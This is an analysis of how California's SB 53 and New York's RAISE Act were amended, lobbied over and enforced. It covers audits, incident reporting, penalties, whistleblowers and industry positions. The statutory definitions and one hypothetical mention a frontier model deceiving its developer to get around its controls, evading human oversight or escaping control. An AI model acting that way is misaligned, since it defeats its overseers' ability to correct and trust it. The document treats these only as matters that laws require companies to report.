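Until July 2025, SB 53 was a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, according to the California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2025).

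The bill did not yet contain the transparency duties at the time of that vote, so the vote does not show unanimous support for transparency. The bill's title then mentioned only additions to the Government Code and the Labor Code. The enacted law also added a chapter to the Business and Professions Code, listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, which contains the duties. When senators voted on the final version in September, eight opposed it.

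Wiener announced the expansion on July 9, eight days after the moratorium vote. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release, presented the new duties as drawing on the experts' recommendations and building on the Senate vote. The influence of the report is easier to see, because many of the provisions match it closely. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, described the new version in detail:

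| Subject | What the California report favored | SB 53 as of July 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Publish the company's practices | Publish a safety and security protocol |
| Testing before release | Publish the results, and how independent any outside testers were | Publish both in a transparency report for each new model |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report to the attorney general within 15 days, and the public may report too |
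| Outside assessment | Expand it and protect independent researchers | Explain whether and how the company uses it |
| Training data and effects of use | Publish more about both | No new duty |
| Companies covered | Do not rely on training compute alone | Those exceeding 10^26 operations, until the attorney general adopts a new definition |

Unlike SB 1047, the July version of SB 53 would have let a company release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but the company would have had to publish its reasons and explain how it reached the decision. The bill would have given the state no power to prevent the release.

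Wiener described the bill as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law. This was mostly accurate, but the bill also required them to publish assessments of the risks from models they used only internally. No major developer was doing that at the time, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Phillips-Robins and Singer found the same shift from liability to transparency in New York's RAISE Act and in a Michigan bill from Sarah Lightner, a Republican, though New York's bill still banned some dangerous releases and Michigan's required annual audits. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, and so was not a neutral judge of its influence.

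For its July 16 hearing, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed strengthening SB 53, as Bennett explained. Developers would have to define dangerous levels of capability and disclose when a model exceeded them, a requirement similar to Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure. They would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent threat. From 2030, they would also need a yearly outside audit. The delay would give the auditing industry time to grow.

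The committee also proposed exempting companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, the same figure that Anthropic had suggested. Ball had by then moved in a similar direction, arguing with Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The California report was warier of thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. It gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

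Even without liability in the bill, two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright in July. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless Wiener amended it. He made further concessions in September, including dropping the audits.

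## What was given up to get SB 53 signed?

Wiener's last amendments to SB 53 were published on September 5, 2025, eight days before the Senate's final vote. They kept the July bill's requirements that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but dropped the outside audits and several other ways of checking what companies say. They also narrowed the range of dangers, models and employees that the law covers.

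### What the enacted law requires

The text that Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives every frontier developer some duties and large frontier developers many more:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Extra duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report | Publish basic facts about each new model | Add summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
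| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days | None |
| Misleading statements | Make none about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish them, and tell staff their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

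In its framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one evades human oversight. The company can change the framework at any time, even to weaken it, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

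The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a flexible approach that lets companies fill in the requirements as they work out best practices. It can also let them comply while doing little. For example, a framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but a developer that hardly uses them can comply by saying so.

The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It lists the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain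 why and keep the full text for five years.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

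If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary every year. It can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

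Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff, and reported that the department could not do the work without extra funding. That estimate included the cost of reviewing incident reports, a task the enacted law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services.

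### Who asked for the changes

*SB 53* (2025), a September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cuts and attributes them to "opposition concerns", but does not identify who wanted which cut. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said soon after the vote that he could not recall many of the details. When the news organization requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

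The best public evidence is therefore two letters from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups, which the Assembly committee reprinted in its July and September analyses. A match between a letter and an amendment does not prove that the letter caused it, since a company or the governor's office may have asked for the same thing in private. The table compares the enacted law with the July bill as the committee amended it:

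| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted law | Who asked, as far as the letters show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Unknown |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million | Unknown |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, unless it explains why it leaves some out | Only models above 10^26 operations, except in the whistleblower rules | The trade groups objected to having to justify exclusions |
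| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Unknown, though the trade groups wanted lighter enforcement |
| Power to update who is covered | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | The trade groups |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | The trade groups wanted narrower definitions in general |
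| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected | The trade groups, in part |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarized for the state in confidence | Unknown |
| City and county rules | Allowed | Preempted | Unknown |

In their September letter, the trade groups thanked Wiener for the concessions but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. If the cuts were made to get the bill signed, they had to satisfy Newsom. His office took part in the talks but has not said publicly what it asked for.

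The amendments also came very late. The Senate staff analysis for the final vote still quoted Wiener's office as saying the attorney general could adjust the law's scope, a power the amendments had already removed.

### The loss of outside checks

Removing the audits weakened the bill most. Under the July text, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether the developer had substantially followed its published protocol (the July name for the framework) and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. The auditor would have had access to whatever internal material it reasonably needed and would have sent a summary to the attorney general.

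The question about clarity mattered because a vague promise, such as one to apply "appropriate safeguards", commits a company to almost nothing. An auditor would have had to point out such vagueness. The July bill also required protocols to describe the company's practices "in specific detail". The Chamber and its allies objected that this much detail would help attackers and tie companies to outdated methods. The enacted law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject. The attorney general can still sue a company that breaks its framework, but now has to find out about the breach without an auditor and prove it against looser wording.

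Opponents of the audits argued that the auditing industry was too young, but the 2030 start date already gave it time to develop. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had argued that a legal deadline would itself encourage an auditing market to grow. It compared relying on companies' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. For the law's first four years, cutting the audits removed only the incentive to prepare for them. The delay also left California time to restore the requirement, and Illinois included audits in its own law in 2026.

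Some other losses got less attention because the September analysis described them only as simpler disclosure requirements. The July text would have required a developer that used outside testers to publish how much access they had before release, whether they were independent, and whether the company had restricted what they could test or say. The developer now has to disclose only the extent to which they were involved. If a company gave a contractor two days with a model and forbade it to discuss the results, the July text would have required the company to disclose both limits. Now the company can summarize the contractor's involvement and leave out the ban.

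The July bill would also have required companies to say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments and to explain why they had released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but the signed law requires neither. On these disclosures, the trade groups got almost exactly what they had asked for in July, which was to rely on existing model cards with a high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside assessment.

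A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or do research. The July bill would have made large developers publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use. Under the enacted law, developers send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature and other agencies, but has no such provision for the summaries, and the office's annual report does not have to cover them.

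A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help a criminal or a foreign government, which is a good reason for confidentiality. The trade groups thought even the confidential summaries were risky and called quarterly reporting unnecessary. The state at least gets regular information that companies were not giving anyone before. But outside researchers, who are far more likely than an emergency agency to notice a weakness in an AI risk assessment, will not see the assessments.

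The amendments narrowed the set of incidents that companies must report. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the July bill would have required the company to tell the attorney general within 15 days. The enacted law requires a report only once the theft has led to death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, when it is too late for the state to prepare. The amendments also removed a requirement to report when a model first reached one of the company's own danger thresholds.

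A rule narrower than the July wording could still have covered actual thefts of model weights while excluding cases such as an employee opening a file of weights without permission. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a short list of reportable harms. Under the law as enacted, the state can get a warning before anyone is harmed only through the deception category, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether the deception was serious enough to count.

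### Fewer dangers, models and companies

The July version of the bill listed assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. It therefore excludes a $2 billion attack on a bank if a gang directs the model through every stage, although the law does cover a model that gives a person expert help with a biological weapon. The trade groups had correctly objected that existing software can also "assist in a cyberattack", but the July bill already counted only harm on a catastrophic scale, which would exclude most ordinary tools.

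The harm must also come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times without posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The law also exempts information that is available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share value. The trade groups had asked for the exemption for public information. They had also tried unsuccessfully to exclude blackmail and theft by deception.

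The amendments also took smaller models out of most of the law. The July bill required a large developer to state in its protocol which of its foundation models it left out and why. The enacted law's publication and mandatory reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer of a smaller model does not have to publish a risk assessment or report an incident, however dangerous the model turns out to be. The law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Its whistleblower rules are broader and protect reports of catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so by his own standard this change made the bill worse.

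Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million spared companies between the old and new thresholds from writing a framework, publishing risk assessments or facing the law's fines. They still have to report incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. In its letters, the Chamber coalition opposed any threshold based on company size, for the same reason as the California report, and did not ask for a higher one. The case for the higher threshold is that young companies have fewer lawyers and safety staff to spare, but a company that can afford a training run of this size can probably also afford to document its safety tests.

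Which developers the law covers depends on training figures that companies keep private. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But Anthropic described itself in its letter of support as a developer the bill would govern. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, which could matter for companies like xAI that share an owner with larger businesses.

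Brookings mentions a worry that companies will avoid the law by restructuring or staying just below its thresholds. The law counts affiliates, which makes restructuring harder, and few companies would turn away customers to save the cost of a framework. It is more plausible that a developer would stay just under 10^26 operations, particularly if more efficient training lets it build an equally capable model below that threshold.

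Because of that possibility, it matters that the attorney general can no longer update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Chamber and its allies had objected that this power let an official without technical expertise make a major policy decision. Elected legislators arguably should decide whom a law covers, but each update now needs a new bill, which gives opponents another chance to block it. Even under the July version, the attorney general could not have added poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier without new legislation.

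### The penalties

The reduction from $10 million to $1 million sounds like a cut of 90 percent, but the July bill reserved the higher figure for a very small group of offenders:

| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Either knowing or dangerous, but not both | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
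| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments therefore lowered the maximum penalty only for repeat offenders in the worst category, and raised it for lesser violations. But the enacted law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document. The amendments also removed a 30-day grace period in which a company could have corrected a first minor violation without paying. The trade groups had asked for 60 days, and complained in September that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million.

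The loss still matters for the conduct the law most needs to deter. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. A company that knowingly hides a danger to protect a major product launch might accept that fine. Under the July bill, a second offense could have cost it ten times as much. Fines for several violations can add up, but the attorney general would have to prove each violation.

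The September text did improve enforcement in one respect. It required large developers to "comply with" their frameworks and made failure to do so a punishable violation in its own right. The July text had required them to write, implement and publish a protocol, which left more room to argue about what implementing it meant.

### Changes that cost little

Letting companies use a system card as their transparency report removed only duplicate paperwork. The ban on local rules was probably a small concession too, since few cities have the staff to evaluate a biological weapons test. The argument for the ban is that a company should not face different rules in San Francisco and Oakland.

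The change to the ban on misleading statements was a reasonable compromise. The trade groups wanted to require the state to prove that a company had misled people intentionally, or at least recklessly. The enacted law excuses a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company that makes an honest mistake after checking its facts, but a company that sincerely believed its model was harmless without testing it could still be breaking the law.

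### The whistleblower rules

Without the audits, employees became the state's main source of information that companies do not control. SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law together protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 with reasonable cause, whether to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. An engineer could report, for example, that the company concealed an incident or ignored its own framework.

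One concession was to let fewer people report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 limits this right to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI found it unclear who qualifies. The term might cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and an employee may have to go to court to find out.

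If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can temporarily block the punishment and order a losing company to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the complaints to directors and officers every quarter.

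The July bill protected many more people than the signed law, including contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. It also barred developers from silencing outside organizations that helped them assess catastrophic risks. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, outside auditors and red-teamers, the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, lost their protection. AI companies often hire contractors for this work. The Chamber coalition had argued that calling contractors "employees" could confuse their legal status, but it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. Wiener's amendments instead left contractors out. Some later summaries don't reflect the change, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which lists contractors among those protected.

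Several of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower scope threatened accountability in a lightly regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said employees would need a "crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough to qualify. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads, and found those laws protect contractors and cover ordinary safety hazards.

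The same article went too far in saying that SB 53 does not protect employees who speak up before harm occurs. The statute protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition is harm that may not yet have happened. The article appears to have treated the four critical safety incidents as the list of what employees can report, but the law uses them to define which employees it covers. Wiener was therefore right when he told a reporter in November that protection applied before or after harm.

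A weaker form of Rosenberg's objection still holds after this correction. An employee doesn't need proof, but does need reasonable grounds to believe that the harm could reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI worried that people would stay silent because nobody can confidently estimate the harm from a new kind of AI failure. It noted that an employee who expects 49 deaths has no protection on this ground, while New York's existing law covers a serious danger to a single person.

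The state's fine for retaliation is also only $10,000 per violation, according to the same analysis, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the transparency rules. The analysis says the threat of damages in a lawsuit will probably deter companies more, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the statute doesn't make clear what money an employee could win, so the cases will be long and expensive. An employee who has just lost a job would struggle to pay for one.

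Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower rules. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that AI companies feared losing trade secrets or being drawn into public disputes by whistleblowers. Hearing mainly from people who understand the risks has some merit. But the July bill already addressed most of the concern about trade secrets. It protected reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, gave no protection for going to the press, and kept the reports out of public records. Excluding contractors did little more to protect secrets, and it left out people who may be the only outsiders to have tested a model before its release.

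Wiener called SB 53 "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report dangerous but legal practices. This protection was new for AI companies in California, where the general whistleblower law covers only reports of violations. The state's health care workers already had a similar right. In November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53.

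## How was New York's RAISE Act rewritten after it passed?

In California, Wiener made his concessions before the legislature's final vote. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later on the condition that legislators drop its toughest parts. The act now copies most of SB 53's wording, but it requires faster incident reporting, sets higher fines for repeat offenders and creates a dedicated oversight office.

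### The bill that passed in June

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. In a memo released with the first version, Bores asked AI companies to have a safety plan, get an outsider to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Amendments removed the outside review and the whistleblower rules before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office believed New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

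The bill that passed still went well beyond disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to publish a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken the law by writing a weak one. The developer also had to install appropriate safeguards and could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

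The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement. A developer was responsible for harm a criminal caused with its model only if the developer had contributed substantially to the harm, could have foreseen the criminal's actions and could reasonably have prevented them.

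California's SB 1047 had contained a similar ban on dangerous releases, but it allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. New York's bill had no such condition, so the attorney general could have enforced its ban earlier, and could also have asked a court for an injunction. If a company's tests had shown that its model could guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen, and that users could easily get around the safeguards, the state could have sued to stop the release before the model hurt anyone. The ban also covered much of a company's own use of a model, because the bill counted internal use as deployment unless the company was training or testing the model.

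Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. This overstates the power, since the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. But a company would have had to decide when to release a model before any judge had ruled on what counted as an unreasonable risk from AI, and it could have been fined up to $10 million if it guessed wrong.

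### Six months of lobbying

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 on June 12, 2025, according to PRIA's legislation tracker page *New York S 6953*, and the Assembly passed it the same day. Hochul then used nearly all the time she had to act on it. A New York governor has 10 days to act on a bill after asking the legislature to send it, or 30 days when the legislature is out of session, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul did not receive the bill until December 9. If she had done nothing by the end of the year, it would have died without a formal veto.

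Both sides courted Hochul in the meantime. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky in Transformer. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores held one too, raising $250,000 for her campaign. A political group funded by AI investors was attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

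Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision so she could collect as much money as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. Supporters of the bill also raised money for her, so the fundraisers alone cannot explain why she sided mostly with its opponents.

The industry's requests are better evidence of its influence. AI companies and start-ups had urged Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and her proposal did so. But it apparently went further than some of the industry wanted. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that Hochul ignored those preferences in her draft. This claim deserves some caution because the sources disliked the draft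 and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

### Hochul's rewrite and the stalemate

Hochul sent her changes to the legislature on December 9, the day she received the bill. She had crossed out the entire text and replaced it with wording almost identical to that of California's SB 53. Her office would not discuss the details, but Bloomberg Government reviewed the document and confirmed the close similarity in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

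The draft removed the release ban and the requirement that safety protocols contain reasonable protections. It gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the draft also dropped the duty to report "security incidents". But Dayen describes a 15-day reporting deadline, so some incident reporting remained. The person may have meant stolen model weights, which companies must report under California's wording only if someone dies or is injured.

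At first, Hochul treated her draft as a final offer, and legislators would not accept so weak a bill, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it."

Hochul and legislators reached a deal within ten days. On December 19, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, Hochul signed the legislature's original bill. In return, legislators agreed to replace it in the new year with a compromise text based on California's wording, with several additions the sponsors wanted.

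### The amending law

The chapter amendment, S 8828, repealed everything the original bill had added to New York's business law and replaced it with a new version. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed the amendment on January 28, 2026, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it as chapter 96 on March 27.

The original bill was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. New York therefore technically banned the release of dangerous AI models for eight days. Companies had little reason to change their plans, because both chambers had already passed the replacement before the ban began.

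| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | As Hochul proposed, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release restrictions | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
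| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Oversight office | None, with reports going to the attorney general and the homeland security division | Not reported | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
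| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

The amendment copied even the introduction to California's law. The New York State Assembly's version of the amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), opens with findings that list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers, although wildfires are a more pressing concern in California.

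### What the sponsors won back

In the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the deal as a list of improvements on California's law. The best known was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state, which starts once a company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating. For example, if engineers find strong evidence on a Monday that a model has deceived the company to escape its controls, and that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the company must tell the state by Thursday.

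The sponsors won back the deadline but not their original list of incidents. The June bill required companies to report the theft of model weights, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses SB 53's narrower list, so companies no longer have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

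The higher penalty for repeat offenders is also a modest gain. A company that broke the law three times could be fined up to $70 million under the June bill, $3 million under Hochul's proposal, and $7 million under the final law. Only large frontier developers can be fined this way, as in California.

New York's law requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its safety framework, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This partly reverses one of Wiener's September concessions. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' frameworks identical. They must cover the same subjects, but the guide overlooks this difference.

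The new oversight office may prove to be the most important addition. Large developers must fund it, which avoids a problem in California, where the Department of Justice said it could not enforce SB 53 without extra money. Under the amending law, published by the New York State Senate, the office can write regulations and consider requiring companies to report or publish more. A new disclosure requirement would therefore not necessarily need another bill, which would face more lobbying and need the governor's signature. But the governor appoints the head of the office's department, so the office is unlikely to go far beyond what the governor will support.

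Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years, naming their main owners and someone who can answer the state's questions. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, giving outsiders their first official record of who accepts that the law applies to them. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which makes the statement a little like a license, but nothing in the text allows the office to reject one because a model is dangerous.

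New York also made it easier for officials to share what they learn. Its office can send companies' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The summaries remain exempt from public records requests. California's law has no express provision for sharing them. From January 2028, New York's office must also publish an annual report on incidents for the governor and legislative leaders, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

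### What they lost

The rewrite weakened the bill most by removing the release ban. Under the final law, a company with a pathogen-making model could release it after publishing a summary of the danger, unless it had promised in its own framework to hold such a model back. The attorney general could seek a fine if the company broke that promise. The only limits on releases are therefore those a company sets for itself, and it can later remove them.

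The rewrite also removed the attorney general's specific power under the bill to seek injunctions. New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek them against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently, but a single dangerous release might not qualify. The rewrite also dropped requirements that companies record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and give the attorney general an almost unredacted safety plan on request.

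Some summaries make the rewrite look milder than it was. Morrison Foerster lists three changes (the revenue threshold, the lower penalties and the later start) and concludes that the core transparency requirements survived largely intact. That conclusion is fair, but the list omits the removal of the ban, which was the main reason the original bill was more than a transparency law.

The change in scope had more mixed effects. A start-up that spends $300 million training a model but has almost no revenue would have had to follow all of the June bill. It now has only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about its models, and the attorney general cannot fine it under the act for ignoring them. But the June bill covered only models whose training used more than $100 million of computing. A company that exceeded 10^26 operations for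 less would have had no duties under that bill, and now has to report incidents.

The sponsors also lost a clause on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky reported that the clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook."

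That complaint is too strong, since the June bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had distilled one model for $6 million would have been exempt until it had distilled about sixteen more at the same cost. The clause would have affected a large developer more if it released distilled versions of its own models, because each version would have needed its own safety tests and safeguards.

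Hochul's use of California's text strengthened a few provisions. It lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50, although the casualties must now result from a single incident. It also added a requirement for regular summaries of risks from internal use. The June bill banned only knowingly misleading statements. The final law also covers careless ones, since a company that acted in good faith must also show that it acted reasonably.

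### How California's law changed the bargaining

When New York's legislators voted in June, SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. By December it was a complete statute that another Democratic governor had signed and the largest developers were preparing to follow. Hochul's long delay therefore gave her a ready-made alternative, so she did not have to draft a compromise or defend untested wording. She could also present uniform rules as a benefit in themselves, which industry lobbyists were doing too, as Axios noted in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*.

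The sponsors had already persuaded the legislature to pass their bill, but they now had to justify each departure from California's law. They mostly won back changes to its wording, such as a shorter deadline or the addition of "in detail", and recovered almost nothing that would have required a different kind of law.

But SB 53 also gave legislators a reason to refuse Hochul's first offer. In the toy example of the governor who wants a law at 3, the legislature accepts a 3 because the alternative is no law. In December 2025, however, SB 53 was about to bind the same companies wherever they did business, even if Hochul vetoed the RAISE Act. An exact copy of SB 53 would have let New York's attorney general punish violations as well, but would have changed little else. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that copy and vetoing the bill.

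Hochul also wanted to avoid that result, because a duplicate of California's law would have made it difficult to present New York as a national leader on AI. The negotiations were private, so outsiders cannot be sure why she gave way, but the concessions fit this explanation. Each gave New York something that California did not have, and none required companies to meet a higher safety standard before releasing a model. In the toy example's terms, the two sides settled at perhaps a 4.

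Before the deal, another of Lapowsky's sources had warned that Hochul was turning SB 53 from a floor into a ceiling. Bores claimed afterwards that the negotiations had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". He was right about reporting and oversight. But on whether a company may release a dangerous model, New York's June bill was stricter than California's law, and by March the rewritten version only matched California's.

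## Why did AI companies accept these laws?

Only some AI companies accepted these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California's legislature passed it. OpenAI looked for a way around SB 53 but later supported the New York and Illinois laws. Trade groups and investors mostly opposed the bills or tried to weaken them. The companies that supported the laws may have had four motives: compliance cost little, they wanted one standard instead of many, they hoped for a federal law that would replace state rules, and they wanted to bind their competitors.

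### Who supported and who opposed the laws

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before the final vote | Supported the final version | Testified for it and suggested amendments |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against it | Pressed Hochul to match California's law, then supported the result | Testified for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Warned that California's AI proposals might be unconstitutional | Gave the same warning about New York's, and backed groups that fought the bill | Is a partner of a trade group that opposed it |
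| Trade groups | Opposed it or demanded changes | Several resisted it, but Tech:NYC welcomed the rewrite | Several opposed it because of the audits |

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to announce support for SB 53, as KQED (2025) reported. By then, Wiener had removed the audits from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters but does not list OpenAI, Google or Meta on either side.

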